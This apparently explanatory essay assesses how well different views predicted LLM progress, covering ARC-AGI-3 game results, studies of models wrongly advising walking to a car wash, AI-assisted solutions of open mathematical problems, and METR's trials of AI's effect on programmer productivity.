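The third version is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Before the launch, the organizers wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that they expected success to require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. People can solve every game. When the test launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Mowshowitz reports, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

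ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups used to test the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the adapted one, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Knowing only which model was playing would therefore not have been enough to predict its score, which depended heavily on what the surrounding software let it retain.

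The organizers had also predicted that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than people, because it would have to explore more. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reports that its prediction was wrong. It had said at the launch that solving the test would not prove that a system had human-level general intelligence. It still holds that view because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of real life.

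The models could not have achieved these results through memorization, because the organizers keep the scored puzzles and games private. Developers can still train models on the public examples and on similar ones they make themselves, and a program can score every attempt, so Karpathy's verifiability rule would predict rapid progress once developers cared about the test. Such training may partly explain the results, but GPT-6 Astra also had to work out the rules of each game. As it played, it invented a compact notation, used it to write down the rules, and planned its moves from them.

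### Sensitivity to wording and lasting limits

The retrieval view was right that unfamiliar wording makes a problem harder for an LLM. The effect was clearest in GPT-4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed a few more tasks and used more tokens. This resembles the preference for probable text in the cipher experiments. Users can avoid unfamiliar wording by describing a problem in the usual terms of its field and explaining any private jargon. To test how much wording matters in their own work, someone who plans deliveries with a model could replace the names of towns and vehicles with made-up codes and see whether the plans get worse. If they do, good results on familiar routes are weaker evidence about how the model will handle new ones.

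Contrary to this view, poor planning was not a lasting limit of LLMs. Kambhampati had based his doubts on training, writing that nothing in the "training and use of LLMs" suggested they could do principled reasoning. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then changed the training. Within days of o1's release, he and his colleagues noticed the difference and called the model an "approximate reasoner", though they stressed that it was far from reliable. Someone who remembered only the slogan that LLMs retrieve and do not reason would have had no reason to change their forecast, and would have been badly wrong about GPT-5 a year later.

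Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solves stacking puzzles with a well-known strategy, moving every block to the table and building the goal from scratch. Someone could therefore still defend the view by saying that newer models retrieve general methods. But if retrieval includes choosing a suitable method and applying it correctly to hundreds of blocks with meaningless names, the view no longer predicts that renaming will make performance collapse, and it no longer gives users a reason to avoid giving a model a new problem.

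## The car wash question

By early 2026 the best models could plan moves for hundreds of blocks, and few users would have expected them to fail at a one-step errand. In February a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots about wanting to wash a car, said the nearest car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

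### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

The question spread quickly. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave it to the models with no other instructions. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 chose "drive". When he asked every model ten more times, five were right every time, 15 were right some of the time and 33 were never right.

A user would have had trouble guessing the five, which were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.5 Pro got four out of ten. GPT-5 got seven, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got none. Someone who believed that LLMs do not think might have predicted the failures, but would have had no way to pick out the exceptions. Anyone who expected models that are good at mathematics to have ordinary common sense would have been wrong about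 most of them.

One of the 11 early successes shows that a single right answer can mean little. Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive", with the argument that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In each of the next ten runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

Wunderlich also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". He remarks that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person, but the two figures measure different things. The survey figure is the share of people who got it right on one try, while GPT-5's is how often one model got it right over repeated tries. A person who has seen the point once would probably see it again. The survey is more useful as a warning that a wrong answer doesn't prove a lack of knowledge,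 since nearly all of the 28.5% who chose "walk" presumably know that a car wash needs a car.

### What distance does to the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked more closely at seven open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. They didn't let the models write an answer. They added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

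s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. A score of 2 means "walk" is about 7.4 times as likely as "drive".

The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance. If the need for the car determined the answer, the score would stay below zero throughout and distance would make no difference.

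Distance made a large difference in all seven models. The car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, only lower. The need for the car reduced the score by a roughly constant amount, which averaged between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Three of the models show how this works:

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Starts to favor driving for coffee | Starts to favor driving to the car wash |
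|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 meters, the need for the car cut Qwen3-32B's odds in favor of walking from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1, a large drop that left its answer unchanged. The model still favored walking at one kilometer. Six of the seven models favored walking at 100 meters, the distance in the main question. The models did little better when the errand was to fill the tank or replace a flat tire.

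GPT-OSS-120B favored driving to the car wash at every distance, although its score fell as the distance grew, as the other models' scores did. It got the answer right because it had only a weak preference for walking, even when the trip was for coffee. In Wunderlich's trial, where it wrote out its answers, the same model was right once in ten attempts.

### Right for the wrong reason

A model may therefore answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to favor driving. To tell these apart, one can change the errand. If the user wants to buy a gift card at the same car wash, walking is the sensible choice. Li and colleagues call the difference between the two results selectivity:

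S = P(drive when needed) − P(drive when not needed)

In an invented example, one model outputs "drive" 95% of the time for the wash and 90% of the time for the gift card, while a second does so 80% and 10% of the time. A test with only the wash question would rank the first model higher. But that model's selectivity is only 0.05, compared with 0.70 for the second, so its answer hardly depends on whether the trip requires the car.

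The researchers wrote 100 such pairs about everyday choices, most of them differing by only a word or two. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can manage. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the better option in each version. In July 2026 they gave the pairs to ten models, seven times each. "Demanding option" in the table means the one that the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving:

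| | Chose demanding option when needed | Chose it when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models more often applied a requirement that didn't hold than missed one that did. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that held, which put it first by the usual measure, but it fell to fourth on selectivity because it applied requirements that didn't hold. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the raters. The comparison somewhat favors the raters, since their judgments determined which pairs were included.

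The models erred most often when an object had to be at the destination, like the car at a car wash. They answered these questions correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other requirements, such as a shop's opening hours or whether it offers a service. GPT-5.4 got 47% of the first kind right and all of the rest. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models gave the correct answer, "drive," 46% of the time on average.

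### Knowledge that goes unused

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that a model that tells someone to walk to a car wash knows the car has to be there but doesn't use that knowledge. They gave 12 models 1,145 requests that could not work, such as refueling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request included numbers that invited a calculation. A response passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not then give a plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, 54.8%, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest, 8.8%.

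These figures make failure look much more common than it is in everyday use, because the researchers tried each draft on a strong model and kept the ones it failed. If the model passed, they rewrote the request to hide the problem better. The resulting collection is useful for studying how models fail, as the researchers intended.

Some responses mentioned the problem but carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1's did on 44% of all requests. Wu and colleagues took such responses from four models and asked again, either naming the problem or dropping the task and asking only about the underlying fact. Each model then answered correctly over 90% of the time. The researchers concluded that the original task had suppressed knowledge the models already had.

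This result is weaker support than it seems. The retested responses had all already mentioned the problem, so it is not surprising that the model had the relevant knowledge. The result doesn't cover responses that never mentioned a problem, which made up 60% of DeepSeek-R1's.

The car wash question itself provides better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 of Jo's trials without special instructions. Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", and the model corrected itself in 19 of them. The follow-up is a leading question, but it doesn't state the answer, and a model with no information about what happens at a car wash could hardly have used the hint. In one of Wunderlich's runs, the same model wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, then chose "walk".

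Quizzing a model on the relevant facts is therefore a poor way to predict its advice, because a model can pass the quiz and still leave the facts out when it answers a practical question.

### Prompts that seem to fix it

If a model has the knowledge, a better prompt might bring it out. Jo compared several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts each. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Adding the facts, including that the user's car was parked in the driveway, raised its score from 0 to 6. Asking it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, helped most and brought the score to 17. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

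The same instruction worked less well inside a long prompt. In Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the short prompt. When the instruction was part of a long prompt for an interview-coaching app, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo blames other lines in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", for encouraging the model to answer before it reasons. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. The explanation is plausible, but the two prompts differed in many ways, and Jo did not separately test the order of answer and reasoning.

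Jo also never asked about the gift card, so the successful prompt may have made the model take the car into account or simply favor driving. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check whether a request was feasible helped both models they tried it on. But every request in the test was impossible, so they could not tell whether the instruction also made the models object to sensible requests.

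Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models using both versions of each question. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. That was asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps, which is fairly close to Jo's method. The same prompt seemed to make GPT-OSS-120B slightly worse. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first barely reduced its misses and made it choose the demanding option needlessly 5 percentage points more often. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the main resource was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's needless choices by 31 points.

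The researchers tested only one wording of each prompt, so other wordings may work better. But a user who finds a prompt that fixes the car wash mistake should also try it on the gift card question before relying on it.

### Comparing the explanations

Several results count against the claim, made by many skeptics, that the failure proves LLMs have no model of the physical world. Most models did well with other practical requirements, when the obstacle was a closed shop or a heavy couch. Rewording the question also helped more than it should if they lacked such a model. When Wunderlich's company, Opper, asked six models "Should I walk to the car wash or take my car?" in its poll *I want to wash my car*, all six chose the car, including GPT-5.4, which often fails on the usual wording. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at working out the rules of unfamiliar games, as ARC Prize documented.

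Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to models giving too much weight to whatever stands out, especially numbers. If so, models should fail more often as the cue gets stronger, and two tests support this. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 19 scenarios, and average accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one. In Wu and colleagues' test, models failed more often when a request contained more numbers. But the number can't be the whole cause, because the "take my car" version also gave the distance as 50 meters. Mentioning the car among the options seems to have been enough to counteract the number's effect.

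Others attribute the mistake to training. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says that models can make such mistakes when they haven't seen a kind of question before. Karpathy uses the same example for his rule that models are weaker where training lacks automatic checks. If this is right, models should learn the famous question but still fail on similar ones. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because it has been on Reddit and "it's been learned". Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite got it right ten times out of ten within days of the question becoming famous, too soon to have learned it. Nobody tested that model with the gift card, so it may just favor driving.

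Ambiguity does not seem to be the main problem, although some people online called the question unclear and the survey shows that it misleads people too. Sonnet 4.5 still failed 14 times out of 20 when the question said where the car was. The reasons models gave also suggest that they had not interpreted the errand differently, since they usually wrote about fuel, exercise and the short distance. Stating the requirement works better. In Li and colleagues' pairs, a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%.

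The pull toward an obvious cue is the most useful of these explanations for predicting the next failure, because it shows which questions to worry about. A user should be wary when something prominent, such as a short distance or a low price, favors one option, but the other is right only because of something the question leaves out. The risk is greatest when the trip requires bringing an object. A user who knew this would have expected trouble with the gas station and the tires, but not needless driving for a gift card. The explanation also doesn't predict which models will fail.

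### Newer models and fresh variants

The models that fail have kept changing. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks collected 89 answers to a similar question from consumer chat apps between March and May 2026. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 in OpenAI's app all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it on, all but GPT-5.4 were right. Grok 4.3 failed on its default setting, which sets the reasoning length automatically, but passed on its fast and expert settings. Mistral's new default model failed in all three modes, although its predecessor had passed in two. Horrocks ran most configurations only once per round, so any one of these results could be luck.

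More reasoning does not reliably prevent this error. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed the question with reasoning turned on and with it turned off. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers that includes questions like this one, extended reasoning improved results only modestly overall and made them worse in some categories.

By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 chose to drive in another Opper poll, but GPT-5.5 still recommended walking to save fuel. When the distance was cut to two feet, GPT-5.5 got the question wrong again, then changed its answer after reading another model's argument. These tests, and Li and colleagues' pairs from July, predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026. Those models probably get the original question right, at least with reasoning switched on. Correct answers would be weak evidence about their common sense, because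 the question is now well known. In one Opper poll, a model's answer named the "car wash test" and cited sources for it.

A new pair of questions is a better test. Suppose a laptop repair shop is an hour away, and the user asks whether to phone the shop or go there. If the screen needs replacing, the user has to take the laptop in. If the user only wants to know what a new screen costs, a phone call is enough. The user can ask each version several times, always in a new conversation, and count how often the advice changes when it should. The user would learn more from ten pairs based on their own work than from a hundred attempts at the car wash question. If another model grades the answers, it should be given only the question and the right answer for that version. When Li and colleagues also told a grader about the hidden requirement, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where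 the requirement no longer applied.

Pairs show how far to trust a model with a kind of question, but the user has to know the right answers already. To check a single piece of advice, the user can imagine following it to the end and see whether it achieves the goal. Anyone who pictures arriving at the car wash on foot will notice at once that the car isn't there. For longer plans, the user can ask the model to list where each person and object has to be at every step before it gives a recommendation.

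## New mathematical proofs

When a language model solves a brainteaser, it may only be recombining similar ones from its training text. Open problems in mathematics are a better test, because no text contains a proof that nobody has found. The test works only if the problem is really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that the model had found existing answers on the internet. That episode fitted the view that LLMs only retrieve, but seven months later an OpenAI model solved a famous Erdős problem that really was open.

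### Which doubts named a limit

Mathematicians who doubted that LLMs could do new mathematics often pointed to weaknesses in the models of the time. In September 2024, Terence Tao of UCLA wrote that OpenAI's o1 could reach a correct solution with many hints, but "did not generate the key conceptual ideas on its own" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He compared working with o1 to advising a mediocre graduate student, and said earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one. His comment was about o1 and did not set a limit on later models.

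In July, Willison (2025) quoted a passage in which Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto listed possible obstacles to AI doing good research on its own, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt added that some or all of these might soon be solved. The list gives readers things to watch, but it includes no specific mathematical problem or date, so no single result could have contradicted it.

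Forecasts about particular problems were easier to test. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, is one of seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people chosen for their forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was solved that November. One event can't show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable, but we can score the forecast by squaring its difference from the outcome, with lower scores being better. The superforecasters score (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

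Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, made the boldest forecast in the other direction in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). In May he bet that progress was "not about to reach a plateau" and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not easily dismiss as easier than expected. He had looked in a model's written reasoning for signs that it searched for ideas much less efficiently than people do, and found no obvious ones. He gave no date or number, but a year without such solutions would have counted against his forecast.

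### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's and Google's gold-medal models at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad solved the same five of the six problems. OpenAI's model worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. The medals therefore gave little basis for predicting research results.

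In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after experts had commented, OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct. Experts had found a mistake in one proof that OpenAI had been confident about.

The result that prompted Gowers's bet followed on May 20. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ)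 pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with so small a δ, the new arrangements eventually beat Erdős's grid by any factor you like as n grows. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it.

On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid motion. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts.

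Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. He had worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering it towards certain approaches while it proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He said Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. Within a day, specialists had confirmed that the steps were valid and that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis. The second check was necessary because the program would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

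### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian counterexample is much easier to follow. It involves a polynomial map, which in this case is a rule that turns three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If two different inputs give the same output, nobody can tell from that output which input produced it.

The Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map's rates of change, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near a given input. If it isn't zero there, different inputs close enough to that point always give different outputs. The conjecture stated that if a polynomial map's determinant is never zero, no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are. This is false for some other kinds of map. On a spiral staircase, neighboring steps are above different spots on the floor, but steps one full turn apart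 are above the same spot. The counterexample shows that polynomial maps can behave this way too, a result Cook (2026) summarizes in the title *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*.

With x, y and z as the inputs, the map is:

- First output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. Now try x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2:

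| Output | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | −13/16 + 9/16 | −1/4 |
| Second | −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 | 0 |
| Third | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 | 0 |

Two different inputs therefore give the same output. A third input, x = −1, y = 3/2 and z = 13/2, also gives this output. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is never zero. This calculation is longer but routine, and every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2.

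In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao calls the verification extremely quick. But a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map, because well over a thousand terms would have to cancel in a typical map of this size. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the counterexample with Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean. They note that the announcement credited a person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

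Mathematicians have since found an explanation that uses familiar ideas. Multiplying a linear expression such as t − 1 by a quadratic such as (t − 2)(t − 3) gives a cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3. Any of the three roots could have come from the linear factor, so three different inputs give the same output. But a small change to the factors moves the roots only slightly and doesn't swap them, so nearby inputs still give different outputs. Surprisingly, a suitable slice of this construction can be relabeled, using polynomials, as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that. This account came afterwards, so it doesn't show how Claude found the map.

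A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. A user who wants to know whether a problem is open should therefore have the model search for recent work. Such a search would also have exposed the mistake about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems.

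### One problem in eleven

A list of solved problems is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many others it had tried without success. The October release included a total. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours of computing on average, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The resulting 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so the success rate was about 9%.

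That figure is rough. Some of the 372 are progress rather than full solutions. The model may also have solved other problems, because OpenAI published only results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. About 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and in November the Xena Project put the share of papers with checkable proof code at about 45%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician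 at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A correct result may also be of little use to a particular reader. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

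For a single problem, 9% is a reasonable starting estimate only if the problem resembles those OpenAI chose and the model is as good as the one it used, which it had not released. A minor question that few people have tried may be much easier than a famous one. The 9% came from a modest effort, and the model might have solved more with more computing. By comparison, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, at a cost of millions of dollars, The Next Web reports.

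The user also has to judge whatever the model sends back. Let s be the chance that it solves the problem, and f the chance that it produces a convincing but wrong proof when it doesn't. The share of convincing proofs that are right is then

s ÷ [s + (1 − s)f]

If s is 9.3%, this share is about 91% when f is 1%, 51% when f is 10% and 17% when f is 50%. Readers can't work out f from the three withdrawals, because OpenAI selected which results to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help in estimating f if the failed proofs were included. A proof in Lean makes f almost irrelevant, as long as someone who knows the subject confirms that the formal statement matches the question.

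It also helps mathematicians when a model reports that it can't solve a problem. A Stanford mathematician has sent the same unsolved problem to OpenAI's Noam Brown after each release of a reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. The models gave wrong answers until July 2025, when one responded that it couldn't solve the problem. This saved the mathematician from looking for the mistake in another wrong proof.

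### Why training was the best guide

Predictions based on training did best, though they gave the direction of progress and not its speed. In 2025, Karpathy's verifiability rule put mathematics among the areas where models would improve fast, and Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* also credits checkable answers for the progress. Yet Litt's list of obstacles, which included "unclear rewards", also came from thinking about training. That concern was sensible, because a program can easily check a competition answer, but research takes months and often has no clear score. Someone reasoning from training in mid-2025 could have been optimistic or sceptical, depending on whether they expected skills learned on short problems to carry over to long ones.

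The track record also showed how fast models were improving. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) describes models that struggled with arithmetic three years earlier and did well in high-school competitions only in 2025. Extending that trend favored Gowers's bet, although nobody could have used it to predict the date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Thinking of models as human-like was less helpful, because few olympiad medalists go on to solve a famous problem, and people who can prove deep theorems don't usually recommend walking to a car wash when the car needs washing.

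The deflationary view led to a wrong forecast only when someone added the premise that a model can't go beyond its training text. Taken literally, that premise ruled out all the results from May onwards. Halvar Flake regards an LLM as a mathematical function but expected LLMs to keep solving new problems, so he had no reason to be surprised.

### Is it still recombination?

One can keep the premise by saying that the proofs are new combinations of old ideas. Ars Technica described the unit distance result this way in June, writing that the model applied existing ideas cleverly but "didn't pioneer any genuinely new techniques". The description is fair. Number theorists already knew the tools in the proof, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalization of Erdős's grid. The number theorist Arul Shankar credits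 the model with "original ingenious ideas". These views may be compatible, since an original idea can be a new way to combine known tools.

Bloom's explanation of why people had missed the construction helps predict where models may succeed. A mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with an unpromising generalization and know the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions, but a model has broad knowledge and can more easily pursue unlikely ideas. This suggests giving models problems where the necessary tools exist but belong to another field, or where experts have mostly tried to prove a statement that might be false. The Jacobian counterexample, which came two months later, fits this pattern fairly well.

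Gowers had found it a relief that the model had disproved the conjecture and not proved it, because he could imagine a model finding a counterexample without deep insight. By October that was less reassuring, because the new manuscripts included proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, says the proof of the weaker form uses many things that people had toyed with but not put together. At first glance, the November proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him. The mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody yet fully understands it, so it is too early to say what is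 new in it.

In March 2026 Tao had said that mathematicians were pretty sure the Riemann hypothesis would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If they were right, Alpöge and Claude found one or the other. But a defender of the recombination reply could call a new connection another combination, and even a new type of mathematics uses older definitions and rules. If every proof counts as recombination, including every proof by a person, the reply can't be used to predict which problems a model will fail to solve.

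To make it testable, someone has to say in advance how distant a combination is out of reach. Gowers suggests a way to measure this, which he developed with colleagues at Cambridge. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints from which they could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible series. Ten bits allow 1,024 possibilities, and forty allow about a trillion, so a system that only tries combinations soon runs out of time. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a short series, starting with "Look for a counterexample". Larry Guth and Nets Katz had earlier proved a result about how many different distances a set of points must have. Gowers thinks their proof would need a much longer series because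 it used several surprising ideas.

A defender of the reply could predict that no LLM will find a proof that needs more than a stated number of bits. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text written before Guth and Katz's proof and asking it to solve their problem. They would first have to measure the hints on experts who didn't know the proof, and Gowers says the measure still needs work, since a short hint can be very surprising. It would be simpler to predict that no LLM will solve a particular open problem by a particular date. Someone who said in March that recombination would never prove the Riemann hypothesis would have known by November 21 that they were wrong.

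## Software and research work

Programming has the most experienced LLM users, and researchers have measured it more closely than any other kind of work. A program can check some of the results, as it can check a Lean proof. But code also has to suit the people who will maintain it, and research requires someone to decide which findings matter. The measurements therefore show how far success with checkable tasks carries over to the rest of a job.

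### What programmers expected and what METR measured

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in early 2025 in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed jobs that the projects needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The jobs took about two hours each. For each job, the researchers chose at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

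The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Over 246 jobs, it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also forecast a cut, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning researchers.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting them. They also knew their projects very well, including unwritten standards, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Becker and colleagues consider these likely causes of the slowdown, but the trial couldn't separate them. We also can't infer much from it about beginners or unfamiliar code. The main lesson is that a programmer's impression of having saved time is weak evidence that they did, even after weeks of practice. To check, a programmer could toss a coin before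 each job to decide whether to use AI, then compare how long the jobs took.

### Why METR changed the design

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less time, and their confidence interval also included zero.

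In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR explains why these estimates of the time saved are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the measured saving will be zero.

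Agents caused another problem, because a programmer who starts an agent on one job and works on something else while it runs can't easily say how long the first job took. METR concluded that programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were weak evidence of how much more. It has since tried other methods, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

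### Time horizons

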